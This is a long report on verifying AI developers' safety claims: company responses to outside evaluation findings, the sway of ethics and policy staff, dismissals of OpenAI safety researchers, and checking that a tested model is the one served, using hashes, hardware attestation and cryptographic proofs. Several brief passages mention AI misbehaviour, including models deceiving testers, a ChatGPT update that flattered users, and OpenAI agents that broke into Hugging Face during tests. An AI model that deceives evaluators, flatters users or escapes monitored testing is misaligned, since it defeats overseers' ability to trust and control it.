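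OpenAI had no known duty to make this change, and the change doesn't seem to have delayed the release. The case is still good evidence that an outside finding can lead a developer to change a model before releasing it to the public, because SecureBio's account includes the dates and the result of the second test.

### How often companies respond to bad findings

A few famous cases can't show what companies usually do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a sceptical essay from June 2025, predicted that test results would not much affect decisions about safeguards, training or release. The Astra delay is one exception, and the withholding of its successor is probably another, but both come from one company during one summer and autumn.

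*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, is a much broader check. Its four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in them. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that the finding was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

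Next, the researchers applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

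Governments did little better. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action for only one of those 40. So a company that ignored a finding almost never faced a legal order to act on it.

The 86% figure may include faults that companies fixed without saying so, so it shouldn't be read as the share of dangers they ignored. A company may keep a fix quiet because an announcement would tell attackers where to look, or because its lawyers don't want a written admission. It may have found the same fault itself and see no reason to credit anyone else. It may also fix the problem in its next model, when nobody connects the improvement with a report from the year before.

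For example, OpenAI clearly acted on SecureBio's finding, which came too late for the study. But if the company's documents had mentioned only a general adjustment to the models' refusals, that change would not have counted as a response under the study's definition, because the company would not have attributed it to the finding.

How much this matters depends on what share of their fixes companies publish with credit, which nobody knows. If they publish half, the 25 documented responses imply about 50 in total, and companies acted on 28% of the significant findings. If they publish a fifth, they acted on 70%. If they publish only one in seven, they may have acted on almost all of them. The study therefore shows only that companies respond to somewhere between about 14% and nearly 100% of significant findings.

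The researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in an attributable and verifiable way. This leaves open how developers actually behaved. A company that silently fixed all 154 problems would be much safer than one that ignored them, but an outsider checking their promises couldn't tell the two apart.

The study would also count a company as having responded if it patched a model months after launch, even though the finding had no effect on the decision to release it. It covers only outside findings, whereas companies produce most of the results that could trigger their own rules. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classes 68% as internal. Nobody has been able to do a similar count for adverse internal results, because companies choose which of them to publish.

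The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended borrowing formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. For example, when a government inspector lists faults at an American drug factory in writing, the manufacturer normally has 15 working days to reply with its plans for correcting them. If AI developers had to answer each serious finding within a fixed time, even confidentially, someone would at least know in which of the 154 cases of silence the developer had made a fix.

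### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a decision record that the company writes before it knows the test results. The record would state the planned release date, the tests, the results that would stop or restrict the release, and what the company would do in each case. The company would give the record to an outsider, add the results as they came in and then the final decision, and let the outsider publish an account after the release. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason, so that they can't choose the measure of success after seeing the data.

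Such a record would have answered most of the open questions about GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had written in early September that it would withhold any model that deceived its testers in more than 2% of tasks, and the model had then done so in 5%, the company could hardly have made up its reason for withholding the model in response to that week's news. The record would also show whether OpenAI applied the same limit to GPT-6.2 Astra.

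A series of records can come close to showing what the company would have done without the rule, though a single record can't. Suppose ten of its models crossed a threshold and ten did not. If the company delayed or restricted eight of the ten that crossed it and only one of the others, the threshold very likely affected its decisions. If it delayed or restricted eight of the first group and seven of the second, it does this to most models, and the threshold made little difference. Collecting 20 cases needn't take long, since OpenAI alone released at least seven models between 3 September and 17 November 2026.

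The series would have to include every model, because the public cases are a biased sample. They leave out dangerous models that a company quietly abandoned and models that it quietly released after a bad result. Someone with access to internal plans, such as an embedded evaluator, would need to confirm that no model was missing.

A company could still cheat by running an informal test, then recording a limit it knew the model would stay under. The evaluator could check the computing logs for earlier runs but might miss a few quick trials. The company could also set its limits so high that no model ever reached them. That would be bad policy, but readers of the record could see the limit and object to it.

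## Whether social scientists, ethicists and policy staff affect releases

A decision record should also include the advice of people who don't build models, because developers often cite such advice as a sign of responsibility. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all describe review councils, policy teams or outside experts who take part in development. Even if all these descriptions are true, an outsider learns little from them, because in most of them the developer claims only that somebody gave an opinion.

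### Four degrees of involvement

Google DeepMind's fullest public example is AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2022, the company explained how it had decided to release AlphaFold's predictions in a free public database. An internal committee that included ethicists and policy staff reviewed the project, and DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and bioethics.

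This is good evidence that DeepMind asked for advice, but outsiders can't tell what it would have done if ten of the 30 experts had told it to keep the predictions private. Consultation is the weakest of four degrees of involvement, which the companies' descriptions tend not to distinguish clearly.

| Degree | What it means | Who seems to have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| consulted | the company asks for an opinion when it chooses to | the outside experts on AlphaFold; OpenAI's Red Teaming Network; Anthropic's Societal Impacts team; the experts at Meta's workshops on possible threats |
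| must be heard | the company has to get an opinion before deciding, but may reject it | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; Microsoft's reviewers of "sensitive uses"; probably Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council |
| must sign off | a release needs this person's approval, but the company's leaders can replace the person | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| can block | nobody who runs the product can overrule a refusal | the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board |

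Some of these placements are generous. Google DeepMind says its council evaluates projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams, but that doesn't establish that a team must wait for the council's view. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI and works closely with the company's policy staff, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the team has a formal say in releases.

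Social scientists and ethicists appear mostly in the first two rows. OpenAI (2025) said its Red Teaming Network included individual experts, research institutions and civil society organisations. In October 2025, the company also set up a council of eight experts on well-being, but said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. By contrast, Anthropic made a physicist, Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024.

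When OpenAI's board created its committee in May 2024, the committee's job was to make recommendations, and Altman was one of its leaders, according to OpenAI (2024). Later that year, OpenAI announced a committee without Altman that could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Its members included a lawyer, Nicole Seligman, and a retired general, Paul Nakasone. These two are probably the clearest case of people from outside engineering with real power over a frontier release, though neither is an ethicist or a social scientist.

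Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say in a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Its independence from the business is also in some doubt, because nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

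### Two cases where advice left a trace

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, records outside advice in unusually specific terms. The company had asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would both reduce this effect. OpenAI released the model that month with a lot of publicity. It wrote in the card that a quiet announcement has limited effect when people can easily try the new abilities.

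So a reader can see what the experts predicted, what OpenAI did and part of its reason. The forecasters evidently did not get their way, but that is more informative than a statement that OpenAI consulted 50 experts, which the card also contains. (The card adds that taking part in the red-teaming did not mean endorsing the release.)

The strongest claim that ethics advice cost a company money comes from Microsoft. In 2018, Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher there, said that "significant sales have been cut off" on the recommendation of its internal AI ethics committee, Aether. If he is right, Aether had more influence than an ordinary advisory body. But Horvitz didn't name the customers, and the decisions were about selling existing technology, not whether to launch a model.

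People who aren't engineers can also influence a model long before its release. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, is the main author of Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Outsiders can read the document and test Claude against it, so this kind of influence leaves more public evidence than a seat on a review council. Writing the constitution shapes what Anthropic releases, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

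### What ethics staff told researchers

Researchers have interviewed ethics staff about how much say they have. The answers are fairly consistent, and mostly discouraging.

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) used interviews and fieldwork to study "ethics owners", the employees whom Silicon Valley companies make responsible for ethics. They had to satisfy outside critics while working within their companies' beliefs that talented engineers can be trusted to sort things out, that technical problems have technical solutions, and that the market should decide what gets built. Objections that didn't fit those beliefs were hard to act on. For instance, a concern that nobody should build the product at all can't be turned into a test the way a concern about biased error rates can.

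In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. Many described companies that acted on ethical problems mainly under outside pressure, such as bad press, and rewarded staff for other work. This matters for verification because it suggests an ethics team's influence rises and falls with publicity. A team that delayed a launch during a scandal might have no such power a year later, even if its formal role hadn't changed.

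*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is a study of about 25 people with AI ethics jobs. It calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to sell their ideas inside their companies. This was difficult because product teams cared most about launch dates, the companies rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the work relied on.

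The last obstacle is staff turnover, which is easy to underestimate. An ethicist with no formal power relies mostly on a product manager's willingness to listen. When that manager moves to another team, the ethicist's influence disappears, although no policy has changed and no outsider could notice.

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops about fairness in AI with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Those without much support often worked around this by attaching their fairness work to reviews that the product team already had to complete, such as privacy assessments, though they worried that doing so compromised the work. Their approach may indicate that compulsory reviews have a force that voluntary ones lack. Privacy reviews are often compulsory because a law requires them.

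The other recurring theme is personal risk. Ali and colleagues found that individuals took considerable risks when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people, and found that money worries and job insecurity often kept them from pressing a concern. Even relatively powerful people often failed to get their concerns resolved.

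These studies explain how influence fails better than they show how often it fails. The samples are small, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but researchers can also easily miss those who have already left or who signed agreements not to criticise their employer. All five studies came out before companies started to publish safety frameworks, and none compared what ethics staff advised with what a company then released.

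### Teams that companies closed or moved

The organisational record fits the interviews, but it is less conclusive than a list of closures makes it look.

Google's AI ethics team lost both its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said she had been fired. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. These cases are evidence about whether ethics researchers could publish criticism, but they don't show whether the team had any say over products before the dispute.

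Microsoft's case relates more directly to a release. Its ethics and society team shrank from about 30 members in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and Microsoft closed it in early 2023. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator could harm artists by imitating their work, and had suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched a test version without adopting the suggestions. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns. Both statements could be true if the company made other changes, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the memo and the launch plan.

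Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, and in November 2023 it moved most of its Responsible AI team into the group that builds generative AI products. Leaked documents from 2025 described a change that may matter more. Reviewers could previously block a new feature on Facebook or Instagram until they approved it, but Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The company said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complex ones. In terms of the four degrees, many reviewers were about to lose a sign-off, which could happen without closing any team.

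In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned after disagreeing with the company's leadership about its "core priorities for quite some time". OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but former staff said the team never got it. Their claim could be checked against computing logs, which made this promise easier to verify than most. Days after the resignation, OpenAI created its new board committee, and Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024) linked the committee to the team's closure in its headline. The committee's role is oversight, so it doesn't replace the team's research.

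Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several people left OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February 2026. A summary by the radio station KFGO covers three cases at OpenAI. A researcher resigned over plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to users being manipulated. An engineer wrote of an "existential threat" from AI. The most relevant case here is that of a safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her and said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Even if OpenAI dismissed her for objecting to the release, this would show that objecting was risky, not that OpenAI had ignored the objection.

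The companies usually reply that the work has moved into product teams. Microsoft's numbers give this some support. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time, far more than the seven it had recently laid off. There is also a good argument for the arrangement, since an ethicist who sits with the designers can change a feature in its first week, while a central team may not see it until the launch date is fixed.

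But moving ethicists can also remove their independence without changing the headcount. Suppose six ethicists report to a head of research who has no stake in any particular launch. After a reorganisation, each reports to a product manager whose bonus depends on shipping. The company still has six ethicists and can truthfully say it has brought them closer to the product. To judge the reply, an outsider would need to know who sets the ethicists' pay and whether a launch can go ahead without them, which companies seldom publish.

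### The safety researchers' gains in 2026

Some employees gained a lot of influence in 2026, but they were mainly elite machine learning researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described scientists who openly clashed with their companies' strategy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also said they had helped push OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California.

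Top researchers have this power because companies compete for a tiny number of them, with pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and can't easily let them leave. Ethicists and policy staff rarely have such leverage, which may be why the interview studies found them relying on goodwill. If a company's ethics depend on who would be expensive to replace, social scientists will probably have the least say.

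The researchers' influence is also hard to determine. Curi reported that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to safety incidents at the same time, and OpenAI attributed its policy positions to the rapid progress of its technology. Curi's examples concern lobbying and donations, not releases.

A later report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), dealt more directly with releases. It drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent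 model to allow for more security.

These replies suggest that executives share some of the concern, but they don't show that staff objections led the executives to act. Staff whose objections had succeeded would have had less reason to talk to a reporter.

### Employees as witnesses

Employees are often the only people who can say whether anyone objected to a release and what happened next. The public hears their evidence only if the consequences of speaking aren't too severe for them.

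Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to threaten departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After the terms became public, Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and dropped the provision. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to end such agreements and protect people who raised concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers both the letter and the dispute over exit terms. An outsider who took former employees' silence before 2024 as a good sign would have been misled.

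OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. Staff can use an anonymous hotline that opened in April 2024, and the policy recognises their right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general. It also distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but describing an unreleased model's dangers in detail is likely to do both. California's SB 53 adds legal protection but probably covers few ethicists or policy advisers.

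The best recent example of insider evidence comes from the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. The New York Times reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), based on messages its reporters had seen. Marcus (2026) reproduced the opening of that article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

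These emails are much stronger evidence than a former employee's memory would be, because the staff wrote them before anyone knew how the tests would end. They contain the objection, the answer and the reason for it. They are also consistent with Sabin's (2026) report in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI failed to act on several signs of trouble in the weeks before the intrusion.

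OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for concerns, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. In the same summary, staff are reported as saying that Brockman and the company's chief information security officer made most day-to-day security decisions.

Even so, two emails can't show how OpenAI usually treats warnings. Big companies receive many, and reporters tend to find the ones that came before a disaster. The exchange would be a rare failure if executives had acted on 190 of 200 warnings in a year, but normal practice if they had acted on only 20. Staff told the newspaper that the exchange was typical, but only OpenAI could count how many warnings it received and how many it acted on.

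### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Duball's early article, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with outside safety evaluators. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later wrote that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

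Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the three cases were quite different.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. He said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while he was working on it.

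Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said that board members and senior executives knew about the work, that he had checked in with his managers, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Jasmine Wang's case involved access to an email account, not evaluators. An executive had given her the access for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that the department had failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

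All three denied being the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that they accused OpenAI of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out or working with outsiders. OpenAI repeatedly denied this.

The two accounts conflict on facts that OpenAI's own records could probably settle. The company says its policies were clear, so it could produce the rule that applied to conversations with METR on the relevant dates. Balesni's messages would show what his managers and the board members had approved, and the IT department should have a record of Jasmine Wang's requests. A neutral investigator could check most of this within days. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish personnel files, but its board committee could still read them.

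The stated reason for the dismissals is weak evidence by itself of whether a company was punishing criticism. Google gave a similar reason for dismissing Mitchell in 2021. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. The resemblance looks bad for the companies, but people who investigate safety problems handle more sensitive information than most staff and have more reason to discuss it with outsiders, so they would break information rules more often even at a company that welcomed criticism. A company that didn't welcome it would also find them the easiest staff to dismiss on that ground.

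It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule and that OpenAI would have overlooked the breach in someone less troublesome. To test this, an investigator would need to compare how OpenAI treated them with how it treated other employees who made similar mistakes.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably made outside verification harder. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to disclose will tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator won't know what is missing. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the case as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he might be expected to side with the researchers, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on who was right.

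Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and on 16 November it announced pilot assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The fear about access was more accurate. Altman had promised on 12 September to give evaluators access like an employee's. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that, and safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Nobody has shown that the dismissals caused the narrower terms.

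### How to make influence checkable

A company that wanted outsiders to believe its ethicists and policy staff affect releases could start by publishing which positions must give an opinion before a release, which must approve it, which can stop it, and who can remove the people in those positions. Outsiders could then see when a dismissal or reorganisation changed who has power over releases. At present, a statement such as "we moved the work into product teams" could describe almost any change in that power.

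The second step is to record objections and their outcomes. Someone who objects to a release would write down the concern and the change they want. The person who decides on the release would answer in writing before the launch, and the company would publish totals. For example, it might report that staff raised 14 objections in a quarter, and that it changed the release in five cases, delayed it in two and went ahead as planned in seven. An outside assessor could read the full entries and check the dates, because a company might otherwise log an "objection" to something it had already decided to change.

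A low quarterly total of objections could mean that the models were safe, or that staff kept quiet after seeing a colleague punished for complaining. A company could also make itself look responsive by encouraging trivial objections and accepting them all. The totals are therefore worth little unless someone can ask the staff about them.

That requires protected interviews, in which the assessor chooses whom to talk to, no manager is present, and the company doesn't learn who said what. The new assessments at OpenAI only partly provide this. Apollo Research, whose terms Mowshowitz quotes, will have a team of six at the company for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

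This rule has a sensible basis, since an employee may be mistaken and a second source protects the company from rumours. For a technical claim, Apollo can often find the second source in the training data or the logs. But if a policy adviser says that an executive dismissed an objection in a meeting, there may be no other record. The rule therefore most restricts the evidence that would show whether advice had any effect. A written log of objections would largely fix this, because the assessor could use it to confirm the adviser's account and would then not need OpenAI's permission to repeat it.

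In Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, the company can request redactions from the public report, but its board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee. This at least gets the evidence to people who can delay a release. But the pilot covers tests of models' alignment, not how OpenAI treats its staff's advice.

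Interviews also need a rule about what employees may say. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In a useful version, OpenAI would list the topics employees may discuss with a named assessor and promise not to discipline anyone for discussing those topics with the assessor. It would also date the rule, so that if it later dismissed someone for talking to METR, both sides could check what the rule was at the time.

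## Whether the model tested can be shown to be the model released

A developer can test a model carefully, report the results truthfully and then give users something different, often without meaning to deceive anyone. What users call a model combines weights, a system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation) and filters that screen requests and answers. The developer can change any of these after testing without changing the product's name.

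The weights change when the company trains the model further or stores each number with fewer bits to save memory (quantization). OpenAI's April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users was broadly this kind of change. Filters can matter as much as weights. SecureBio's results for early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra depended on whether they had separate biological filters, so two honest reports on the model could have reached opposite conclusions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

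### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

The best-known mismatch between the model tested and the model released involved LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two models that anyone could download. It advertised the larger one, Llama 4 Maverick, partly with an LMArena score of 1417, which put it second, but attributed the score to "an experimental chat version".

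Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers soon noticed that the experimental version on LMArena was not the one Meta had released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported on 12 April that the standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

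The fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard have almost the same score. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets, and blamed uneven results elsewhere on services that were still setting up the model. That could explain some users' complaints, but Meta had also entered a different model on the leaderboard from the one it released. Its announcement was literally true, but a reader who missed the word "experimental" would have been misled. People could catch the difference because Maverick's weights were public, and they would have had nothing to compare if the model had been closed.

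Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the month before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points (an illustrative figure), the best score would be about 20 points too high on average, and a company that published only that score would look better than it is. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller competitor on the leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine that year.

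The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the entry if it finds a difference. The written confirmation is only another promise, but Arena also marks early scores as preliminary until the public version has collected enough new votes. Testing again after release checks the developer's claim and also corrects for scores that were high by luck.

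### Fixing the weights with a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. For a common 256-bit hash, finding such a file by guessing would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

A developer could use a hash as follows:

1. Before testing, it computes the hash of the weights and deposits it with an outsider, with the date.
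2. The testers compute the hash of the file they test, and include it in their report.
3. After release, somebody with access to the company's servers computes the hash of the weights in use and compares the two.

Hashing a model's weights takes little time. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights fill about 800 gigabytes, and a machine that reads 2 gigabytes a second could hash them in under seven minutes. A company can publish the hash without revealing the weights.

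The third step is the difficult one. Anyone can hash a model they have downloaded, but only the company can hash a closed model on its own servers, and it could hash the right file while serving another. An embedded evaluator could watch, though probably not all the time. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt or filters, so those need their own hashes. A mismatch doesn't prove bad faith, because quantizing the model changes the hash completely even if its answers barely change.

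### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation lets someone check what a computer is running without trusting its owner. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program at startup and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this into a procedure for testing AI models:

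1. An enclave starts a published program and produces a signed statement of what it is running, along with a new encryption key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends its weights, and the auditor its questions and scoring code, both encrypted so that neither can see the other's material.
3. The enclave runs the test. It signs a record that links the hashes of the weights and the test to the score, and publishes the record in a public log.
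4. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the audited model and its score.

This would catch an honest mix-up as well as a deliberate swap. But the procedure lets a developer test a quantized copy and serve the full model, because an enclave can certify that the copy was made from the full model. That doesn't establish that the two behave alike. In the prototype, a quantized version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full-precision model, although some of that gap came from other settings.

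The prototype was also slow. It ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, while a graphics processor without an enclave produced 202. A test that needs 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but according to their data that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave, and adding the enclave more than doubles the cost.

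Most of this overhead came from the choice of processor. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured attestation on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor made for AI, using a similar 8-billion-parameter model. Total output fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. A busy commercial service is much closer to the 64-request case, so speed is no longer a good reason to refuse attestation for a model that fits on one chip. The case for larger models is less certain, because the biggest need several graphics processors and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the technology did not yet work across more than one.

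Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, and noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's guarantees for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. Such attacks are a bigger problem when the company under suspicion owns the data center. The signed hash of a program is also useless to someone who doesn't know what the program does, so a developer would have to publish the software that serves its model, or let an auditor read it and vouch for its hash.

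### Proving the computation itself

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular answer came from particular weights, and it doesn't rely on any chip. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

The company first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the weights W. For a prompt x and a random seed r, it then has to prove that the answer y equals F(W, x, r), where F is the model's exact sequence of calculations. Its server records the calculation's intermediate numbers and encodes them as polynomials. If every step was correct, certain equations between the polynomials hold at every point. The verifier only needs to check them at random points, because two different polynomials almost never agree at a random point.

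If two different polynomials are linear in each of their n variables, the chance that they agree at a random point is at most n/|F|, where |F| is the number of values each coordinate of the point can take. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a long prompt produces about 600 billion numbers, which fit in a polynomial with 40 variables, and each coordinate can take about 2¹²⁴ values. A false equation therefore passes one check with a probability of at most 40/2¹²⁴, or about 2 in 10³⁶. Other steps add to the risk, bringing the total for the whole proof to about 1 in 10³¹.

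Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg reports results for his own system, Sable, and describes FlashProve, a rival system from Anthropic. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard dispute.

| System | Model and parameters | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
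| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | yes |

These systems differ in what they prove. A Sable proof covers a complete reply, including the random choices between possible words, while a FlashProve proof by default covers one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. Each Sable proof leaks a little about the model's weights, and someone could work out the weights from about 19,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models.

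Cost is no longer a major obstacle to proving which model produced a test's answers. Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it, but costs only 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving 1,000 test answers of that length would take one graphics processor about 26 hours and cost $64, compared with the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues expect for their cheapest audit. Proving every answer given to customers would be far too expensive, because it would multiply the cost of each request by more than 40. A company could instead prove a random sample, as long as it had to give each answer before learning whether it would have to prove it. If the company swapped the model on 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have only about a 5% chance of missing every swap.

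The harder problem is that Sable and FlashProve both need an altered model. Ordinary AI arithmetic rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on what else is running, so there is no single correct answer to prove. Both systems use exact integer arithmetic instead. In Solberg's test, the integer version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token as the original in 86% of positions. A developer would have to serve the integer version to customers, or the proof would identify a model that no customer uses.

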